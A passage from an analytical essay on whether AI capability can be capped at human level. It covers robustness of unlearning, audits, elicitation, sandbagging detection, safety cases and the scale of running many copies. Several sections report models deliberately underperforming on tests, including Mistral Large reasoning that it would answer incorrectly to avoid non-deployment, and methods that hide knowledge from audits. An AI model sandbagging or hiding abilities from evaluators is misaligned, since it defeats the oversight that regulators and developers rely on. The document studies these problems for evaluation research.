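where $F$ measures how much unwanted knowledge the model shows, $R$ how much it has lost on everything else, and $\delta$ is any change to the parameters of at most size $\rho$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. This protects the model only against changes of about that size, and an attacker can train for longer.

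Sharpness may not be the whole explanation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even further training on unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, and calls the basic mechanism poorly understood.

Audits have become better at finding what remains inside a model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 public models that were supposed to have forgotten facts about invented authors. They asked questions about a forgotten author and translated the activations in the model's middle layers into the words that later layers would tend to produce. Then they counted how often the author's name was among the ten likeliest words even though it didn't appear in the answer. If $A$ is this rate, the score is

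$$J = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the model has no more internal access to the names than one that never learned them, and 1 means unlearning changed nothing inside the model. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the model that was never taught the facts. Models with higher scores also needed fewer retraining steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). The score could not predict which facts would return.

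Some unlearned models seem to have actually lost the facts. Song and colleagues compared settings of RMU and gradient difference that a separate test of the models' internals had rated as deep or shallow deletion. After retraining on facts about some of the authors the models had been made to forget, the shallow versions recovered 70% and 80% of the test items about the others, while the deep versions recovered none and 2.5%. The deep version of gradient difference also scored better on general usefulness than the shallow one, so thorough deletion doesn't have to do more damage.

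This is a big advance over the 2024 results, but the problem was easier. The models had learned about the invented authors in a separate, later round of training. Deeb and Roger had already found that two of their three methods removed facts learned this way fairly well, with recovery rates below 35%, although the same methods failed on facts from pretraining. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, where it appears in many contexts.

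A developer also can't get deep deletion just by training a model to pass the audit. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for a high audit score $J$, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of items that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder for the audit to detect without deleting it.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found another way to mistake suppression for removal. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's activations, whether the model had memorised a passage, then altered the model to suppress this signal. The classifier's accuracy fell below chance, but the activations for memorised and other passages were still easy to tell apart. An auditor can still use a classifier that is nearly always wrong by reversing its answers.

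### Training a fresh copy

A more robust approach is to train a new model on the outputs of the unlearned one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why this helps with an experiment in which the unlearning looked as good as possible, judging by the model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. They trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the oracle in the same way.

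All three models now behaved alike, but the one that used to know Korean relearned it much faster than the others learned it. Training on outputs changes a model's parameters only as much as is needed to change its predictions, so most of what the model had used for Korean was probably still there. The model that started from random parameters had no earlier knowledge of Korean. It learned only what it needed to reproduce the oracle's behaviour, and it later learned Korean at about the same speed as the oracle.

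A developer who needs unlearning has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The fresh copies again resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This method requires less labeling than filtering. The developer has to label only a small sample of unwanted text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data in these experiments, because the unlearned model's predictions steer the copy away from the rest.

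Training a copy from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They set the student's starting parameters to

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ (not the same as RMU's $\alpha$) sets how much of the old model to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model itself, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing of that model is left. The student then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it has regained the wanted abilities. A larger $\alpha$ makes the result more robust but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation.

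For a frontier model, that would still be very expensive. The expense is easier to justify if a company already plans to train a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's outputs, because it could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

The evidence from realistic models is weaker. Lee and colleagues also tried a mild version on the WMDP knowledge of a 2-billion-parameter model. The treated model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which may explain the lower score. Even the best result only matches filtering, which a determined attacker with suitable text can also undo.

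### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even if a developer removes knowledge from a model perfectly, the model can still use that knowledge when somebody supplies it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes every trace of tigers, a user can write in the prompt that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would no longer understand zebras.

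This applies equally to a model that never saw a tiger, so no improvement in unlearning can solve it. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing in their filtered models. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to have limits too, because a harmful project can consist of questions that each look harmless.

How much this matters depends on how much information the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but years of laboratory experience would take far more writing, and a user who could write it all down might not need the model. However, a more capable model can work out more from less information, so removing facts gives less protection as reasoning improves.

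### Lowering an ability to a chosen level

All these methods need a boundary between what to remove and what to keep, and some skills have one. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, unlearning reduced a small model's accuracy at multiplication and division to 1.3%, while the model still got 80% of additions and subtractions right. General reasoning has no such boundary, which is also why filtering can't keep a model from learning it.

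RMU's two terms show what would happen if a developer used the same text for both. If training could choose each activation freely, the smallest total loss would be at

$$h_t = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\,h_t^0}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is the original activation, scaled down, plus a constant. Adjusting $\alpha$ would change how badly the constant disrupts the later layers, but disrupting an expert's reasoning doesn't make it like that of a person of average ability. All the original information would also remain, and further training could teach the later layers to subtract the constant and scale the rest back up.

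Deeb and Roger's experiments support the same conclusion. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the supposedly forgotten dates. The added strength did further damage to the model's general performance but did not remove more of the knowledge.

The measured side effects aren't a usable way to lower general ability either. MMLU scores fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in Li and colleagues' experiments and by 1 to 12 in Che and colleagues' comparison. The methods at the upper end of that range ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, yet it still answered about half the exam questions correctly. A developer who relied on such damage could choose how severe it was but would have little control over which abilities suffered.

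Lee and colleagues' damage-and-repair method comes closest to letting a developer adjust a model's level of capability. They usually stopped the repair when the student had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, and a developer could stop much earlier. But this would be like ending ordinary training early. Chance would largely determine which abilities ended up stronger than others, and anyone with the parameters and enough computing power could continue the training.

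## Whether tests can show that a model is below the cap

However a developer caps a model, somebody has to check that the cap worked. That requires an upper bound on the model's ability, meaning good evidence that nobody could get more out of it than the cap allows. A test score is only a lower bound. A model that solves 40 problems out of 100 might solve 70 with clearer instructions or more time to think.

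### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model fails in all of 60 independent attempts to break into a test server. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

If a model fails every attempt at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is no more than roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 60 failures, for example, the limit is about 5%.

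This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying too. A model that succeeded 4.9% of the time would have a 95% chance of breaking in at least once in 60 further attempts. Testers would need to see about 58,000 failures and no successes to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of getting in.

The limit also applies only to that server, prompt, set of tools and amount of thinking time, and only if the model is trying to succeed. If the model fails on purpose, running the same test another thousand times won't show what it can do.

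*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself, so it can tell a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out.

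### How far a score can rise without retraining

The difference between the best score testers get and the best score anyone could get is called the elicitation gap. If the testers' best score is $S$, the gap is $g$ and the cap is $c$, the model is under the cap only if

$$S + g < c.$$

Testers know $S$ but have to estimate $g$, which can be large. Even small changes in wording can affect how well a model performs. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a range of prompts on models that weren't hiding anything. Some prompts that seemed unrelated to the task still raised the scores, and different models responded to different prompts.

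More computation also improves performance. In TasteVal, Opus 5.0 became more efficient at research as it generated more text. With enough attempts, a model that succeeds 2% of the time can become almost certain to succeed at least once, provided that someone can recognise the attempt that worked. That is easy when the task is to break into a server. Tools can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. They might do so for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which could use the missing facts once they had them.

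None of these gains requires changing the model's parameters, so they can come after testing ends. Testers can leave room for such improvements, but they can't test the model with tools that don't exist yet.

### Too few tasks that models fail

Testers can only find the upper limit of a model's ability with tasks that are too hard for it, and those are running out. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval went up to 60 hours. The model succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left too few long ones to show where its ability ended, and newer models are even stronger.

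Longer tasks are expensive to make. Paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to provide a human comparison, would take 3,200 hours of their work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time the test was ready, a new model might be able to pass it.

A human-level cap makes the shortage worse because the tasks have to be ones that skilled people can do and the model can't. Unsolved mathematical problems don't help, because a model that fails to solve them could still be far above human level. As models improve, fewer suitable tasks remain, and for a model that matches people at everything there would be none. That model would be at the cap, so the lack of tasks wouldn't be a flaw in the tests.

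### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A developer might train a model to do it, much as Volkswagen hid the high emissions of its diesel cars. A model might also do it without anyone intending it to. A cap would make both more likely, because a high score could stop the model's release.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) observed unintended sandbagging in Mistral Large, an open-weight model. They told it to do its best on school mathematics problems, but put a developer's note among its files saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved only two-thirds of 30 problems. In one case it wrote in its reasoning, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range."

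Nobody told the model to fail, but the researchers did arrange for it to read the note. Most models in real use will never see such a note, but some can detect from other clues that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's performance in a test, good or poor, would be the same elsewhere.

Reading a model's reasoning can help testers detect an intent to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, models in that study wrote that they would underperform but then produced correct code. But this monitoring works only while models write down their plans, and a model trained to underperform may not need to plan at all.

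### Training a model to show what it can do

To find out which methods reveal hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with a billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

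Fine-tuning on correct answers worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Training in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

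If a model's programming score jumps after it trains on one worked solution, it must already have had most of the skill, because one solution can't teach a model to program. The training only had to change which behaviour the model used. Relearning tests for unlearned models depend on similar reasoning.

But the demonstrations have to be good. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the trained model did better than Llama 7B but worse than it could with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

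This is less of a problem for a human-level cap than for other limits. Testers only need to know whether a model reaches human level, not how far it exceeds it, and skilled people can provide demonstrations at that level. Long tasks are harder to demonstrate because writing out every step of a month's research would be very expensive, and a model might be unable to follow an expert's way of working closely enough to benefit.

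Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one may use reinforcement learning instead. This works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 practice attempts. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model being imitated hardly ever found a correct solution. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that hid a skill throughout reinforcement learning, though training on correct demonstrations quickly brought it out.

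### Adding noise

Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no demonstrations: making small random changes to a model's parameters. They reasoned that these changes should make an ordinary model worse but might make a sandbagging model better, because whatever makes it hold back may be more fragile than the ability being hidden.

They added random noise at 100 different strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and recorded the best score. The improvement ratio is

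$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. On the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge, the ratio for a small Mistral model was 1.05 when it was trying and 2.48 when its prompt told it to answer wrongly. For Llama-3-8B, the two figures were much closer, at 1.07 and 1.18. With the right noise, Mistral Large solved all 30 of the problems on which it had held back, and no longer mentioned the note in its reasoning.

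A simple classifier that used only this ratio told sandbagging from ordinary behaviour with 96% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. But if only one model in 100 were sandbagging, and the classifier were right 96% of the time about both sandbagging and ordinary models, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

Some of the improvements may also not reflect recovered ability. A model that tries to answer wrongly can score below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test, so noise that only made it guess at random would raise its score. The school mathematics problems are better evidence because they were not multiple choice.

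### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a more realistic trial with researchers from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. Taylor and colleagues describe how a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models were sandbagging, and they did much better on some tests when given a password. The red team had trained both to imitate a smaller model so that their mistakes would look natural. It had also given two of the other three models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

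In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
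| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but had wrongly accused all three honest models. It recommended Cedar, the other sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Training access then let the team catch Cedar and clear Maple, an honest model, but it lost confidence that Oak was sandbagging. It ended with one of the two sandbaggers caught and two of the three honest models wrongly accused. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average.

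Yew was an otherwise unmodified small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team found it suspicious partly because they expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable, even though they had another copy of the same small model for comparison. A model's apparent size can therefore be a misleading guide to its ability.

Reading answers failed because Cedar made the same sort of mistakes as the small model it imitated. Prompting also failed, because honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones. Probes, simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's activations, were more promising. They gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. When Taylor and colleagues added noise after the game, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model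 was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, too small a difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

Training on one correct solution to the task in question worked best, raising Cedar's performance above the level it reached with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks didn't help with Oak, because Oak held back on only one kind of task.

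This training also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 points in one case, so it was an imperfect way to catch sandbaggers. That matters much less for a cap, because a regulator checking whether a model is under the limit doesn't need to know why its first score was low. If training on one example takes an honest model over the limit, the model is too capable anyway. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that bringing out full performance may be more practical than detecting deliberate underperformance.

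The evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice game. A password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. All the tasks also had clear right answers, unlike a question such as which research project a laboratory should fund.

### What studies from 2026 add

Later results make fine-tuning look less dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four locked versions of Mistral models. Two had ordinary password locks, and two had locks made with "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by versions based on a plain pretrained model and on one that could follow instructions.

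| Method | Password, plain | Password, instructed | Circuit-broken, plain | Circuit-broken, instructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

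The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They measured which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, tended to be active together when a model was sandbagging and when it wasn't. They found that groups of heads became less closely linked during sandbagging, and then trained small adjustments to the heads that had changed most.

Their method was the most consistent, but no method was best for every model. Putting a few examples in the prompt, which takes almost no compute, recovered much more capability than full fine-tuning did from the password-locked models, but much less from one of the circuit-broken models. A tester who relied on any single method could have badly underestimated at least one of the four models.

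Testers could also borrow a method that psychologists use to catch patients faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score close to chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four choices, a guesser should get 25 right, give or take about 4, and would almost never get as few as 10. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that this test didn't work on small language models prompted to underperform, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shows that testers can detect this habit in one such model by shuffling the options, but warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers. Cedar, which copied a real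 weaker model, shows how that might happen.

### The argument that a model can't do it

Engineers in fields such as aviation write "safety cases", which set out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an aircraft's designers work to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. An inability argument for AI therefore depends heavily on tests. It needs a chain of claims like this:

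1. The evaluators have identified the main ways the model could cause the harm, and the abilities each would require.
2. The test tasks are a fair substitute for those abilities, so a model that could cause the harm would do well on them.
3. The testers brought out the model's best performance, and it wasn't sandbagging.
4. That performance was below the limit.
5. Better prompts, new tools or further training won't take it over the limit while the argument is in use.

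The argument fails if any of its five claims is false. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%.

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes three ways to support such an argument. A developer can show that a new model scores consistently below an older one that evaluators have already judged safe. It can test whether the model has a "bottleneck" ability, one that the harm requires, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate much of the dangerous project with harmless materials and measure whether people who use the model get further than people who don't.

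Comparing a model with an older one is the easiest test, but it can't show that a company's most capable model is safe, because evaluators haven't already judged a stronger one safe. Simulations give more direct evidence, but these studies can take months, and companies now release models much faster than that.

Developers are finding it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic could use test results to show that earlier models were below its threshold for automating AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out those tests in early 2026, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. They said it couldn't. The researchers knew the work well, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its own staff than a test they could repeat.

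When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, it can argue that its safeguards are good enough to contain the risk. OpenAI did this in effect when it tightened security around Astra. The Frontier Model Forum also allows a company to argue that a new model is no more capable than an existing one with adequate safeguards, and to give it the same protection. These may be reasonable ways to manage risk, but they aren't evidence that a model is below the cap.

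### Wide margins and outside evaluators

A supporter of caps could reply that evaluators don't need to measure a model's ability exactly if it is far enough below the cap. Suppose the cap is a score of 70% on some set of tasks, and the best elicitation methods have never raised a similar model's score by more than 30 points. A model that scores 20% is then very probably under the cap. A score of 65% would be almost useless as evidence, because better elicitation could easily raise it above 70%.

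Password locks could help testers decide how wide the margin should be. Before testing a model, they could hide a known skill behind a password in a copy of it and ask another team to recover the skill without the password. If the team regularly got within 5 points of the true score, the testers would have some reason to think their methods only slightly underestimate what a model can do. They should still allow a margin of more than 5 points, since a model that is really sandbagging might be harder to unlock.

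The upper limit of an older model's abilities is also easier to establish. After millions of people have spent a year trying to get the most out of a model, it is much less likely to have a large undiscovered ability than it was on the day of release. Comparisons with older models therefore provide some useful evidence.

Independent evaluators would make the evidence more trustworthy, because they don't profit from a low score. They would need permission to fine-tune the model, as the auditing games showed, and enough time to do it on every important kind of task. The employee-like access that Amodei wants for outside evaluators might provide both. Evaluators would also have to repeat the tests when new tools or prompting methods appeared.

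A wide margin makes the permitted models less useful. In the example above, a cap of 70% would allow only models that scored below 40%, so the developer would give up much of the ability that the cap was supposed to permit. This loss is hardest to accept for programming, where the best models may already exceed any limit that a careful tester could certify.

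## Whether many copies of a capped system stay within human limits

A cap on a model's capability limits each copy but not what many copies can do together. Even if a model has passed every test and really is no more capable than a skilled person, anyone with its parameters and enough chips can start thousands of copies, run them at faster than human speed, and have them share what they find.

### Faster, more or better

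*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, compares his three forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that does what an ordinary human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many fields. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a person and far more intelligent.

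A cap on how well a system thinks does not limit how fast it thinks or how many copies run. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's hardware limits would also slow the machine down, but no limit on a single machine restricts how many machines people build.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually lead to the other two. Enough human-level researchers, or a few very fast ones, might in time design a system that thinks better than any person. If so, a cap on quality won't last unless something also limits speed and numbers.

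Making a system ten times faster can help more than running ten copies of it, because a group needs work that it can divide, and its members lose time communicating. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once might find it only a little sooner than one.

### How many copies a training budget could run

Training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations for a model that uses $N$ parameters per token. Generating one token takes only about $2N$, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The computation that trained a model could therefore generate

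$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens. The model's size cancels out, because a bigger model costs more to run in the same proportion as it costs more to train.

If $D$ is 10 trillion, the developer could generate 30 trillion tokens. Suppose a worker produces 10 tokens a second, about three times the speed of ordinary speech, for 2,000 hours a year. That makes 72 million tokens a year, so 30 trillion tokens equal about 417,000 worker-years. About 95,000 copies running nonstop at the same speed could generate that many tokens in one year.

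This is an idealised figure. One omission is the cost of context, the text that a model has to take into account as it writes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a fuller formula for the operations per token:

$$2\,(N + 2\,\ell\,d\,c),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and $c$ is the number of tokens in the context. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions (175 billion parameters, 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers), the cost of each token doubles once the context reaches about 74,000 tokens. Agents also read far more than they write, and the model has to process those tokens too. On the other hand, reinforcement learning adds to the training budget, and a company usually owns more chips than it used for one training run.

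The biggest uncertainty is how many tokens a year of skilled work takes. OpenAI's own use allows a rough check. In October, its agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices. Simon Willison's cost calculation for GPT-6 Astra implies a public price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price and 10 tokens a second, 5.7 workdays of output would cost about $82, so OpenAI's agents seem to use about 29 times as many tokens as the estimate assumes. Dividing the estimate by 29 leaves about 14,000 worker-years, still the workforce of a large company. This check is crude because it mixes an average with a median and assumes one model's price for everything. It also suggests that a year of an agent's work costs about $105,000, so money as well as chips may currently limit how many agents can run.

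Karnofsky made a similar calculation on Cold Takes in 2022 and got a much larger number. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The table compares his assumptions with those above, for a model with a trillion parameters.

| | Estimate above | Karnofsky's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
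| Operations to train the model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Copies that could run nonstop for a year | about 95,000 | about 300 million |

His training budget is about 17,000 times larger and each copy needs five times as much computation. Together, these two factors account for the whole difference. He took his figures from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the smaller budget is closer to current practice.

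Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the exact number of copies, because he expects the first ones to create more. They could earn money to rent hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies would protect people, since the companies' AI systems might coordinate with each other instead of with their owners. In that post he assumes the systems are hostile and willing to cooperate, and asks only whether they could win.

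In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimates that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His estimate assumes the computing clusters that companies expected to have by about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people, though Amodei notes that experiments and slow software might delay them.

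### Many attempts at one problem

Copies can make up for low ability by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k, is 99.4%. This is useful if a reliable checker can identify the successful attempt.

Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite. This benchmark is a set of real faults in published software, where each program's own tests can check a repair. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt each.

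Repeated attempts were also cheap. Five attempts per fault by the weaker DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. A cap that allowed the DeepSeek model but blocked the two stronger ones would have made little difference to anyone willing to run the DeepSeek model five times per fault.

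But repetition can't replace every kind of ability. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. The actual total was 56% because the model almost never succeeded on some faults. In a test of competitive programming, 10,000 attempts raised the success rate of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 0.02% to 7.1%. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues think were trained on less code, solved none of the problems.

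Repetition also helps much less without a good checker. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% when given 10,000. Brown and colleagues had software choose one final answer for each problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The share of correct choices rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the same increase in attempts. Even program tests are imperfect checkers. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same repair.

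Running many copies helps most on tasks where success is obvious, including some that a cap most needs to prevent, such as breaking into a server. It helps less with choosing a business strategy, because a company may wait years to find out whether it chose well.

### Long tasks in small steps

Copies can also check each other. At 99% accuracy per step, a single agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Suppose instead that three copies do every step and the majority decides. The chance that at least two are right is

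$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9997,$$

which raises the chance of completing all 100 steps to 97%. This assumes that the copies make their errors independently.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In 2025, leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

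Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Software collected answers until one answer led every other by three votes, then passed the new position to the next copies. The system completed the puzzle without error.

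The mathematics explains why such a small lead was enough. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and has only one wrong competitor, the right answer will be first to lead by $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each copy made one error per 1,000 answers, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of getting all the moves right. Requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. For a puzzle a thousand times longer, a lead of four would give the same 99.9% chance.

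The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a short program can solve it and every step is equally simple. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that weak copies can carry out a very long plan, but not that they can come up with one. The researchers tried a more general version, in which copies also vote on how to divide up the problem, and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

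### Where more copies stop helping

Voting makes a group worse when its members are usually wrong. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of choosing the right one of two answers. A majority vote of three copies is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 2% of the time. Adding votes makes the group more likely to choose the answer its members favor, which here is the wrong one.

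Shared errors also limit the gain. If half of the 1% error rate in the 100-step task comes from steps where all the copies make the same mistake, three-way voting raises the chance of success from 37% to about 60%. Adding more voters hardly improves it.

Meyerson and colleagues found some errors of this kind. When they ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, it never failed at the same step both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. A few steps were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format removed some of the shared errors. All the copies used the same model, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest that using different models would make errors more independent. But models trained on much the same text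 could still share mistakes.

Running more copies can also be a poor use of computation. Brown and colleagues compared many attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same number of operations for each. The smaller model did better on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better at competitive programming.

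Some work has to be done in order, however many workers there are. If one-twentieth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the last, and the copies divide the rest perfectly, a thousand copies will finish it about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million will be hardly any faster than a thousand.

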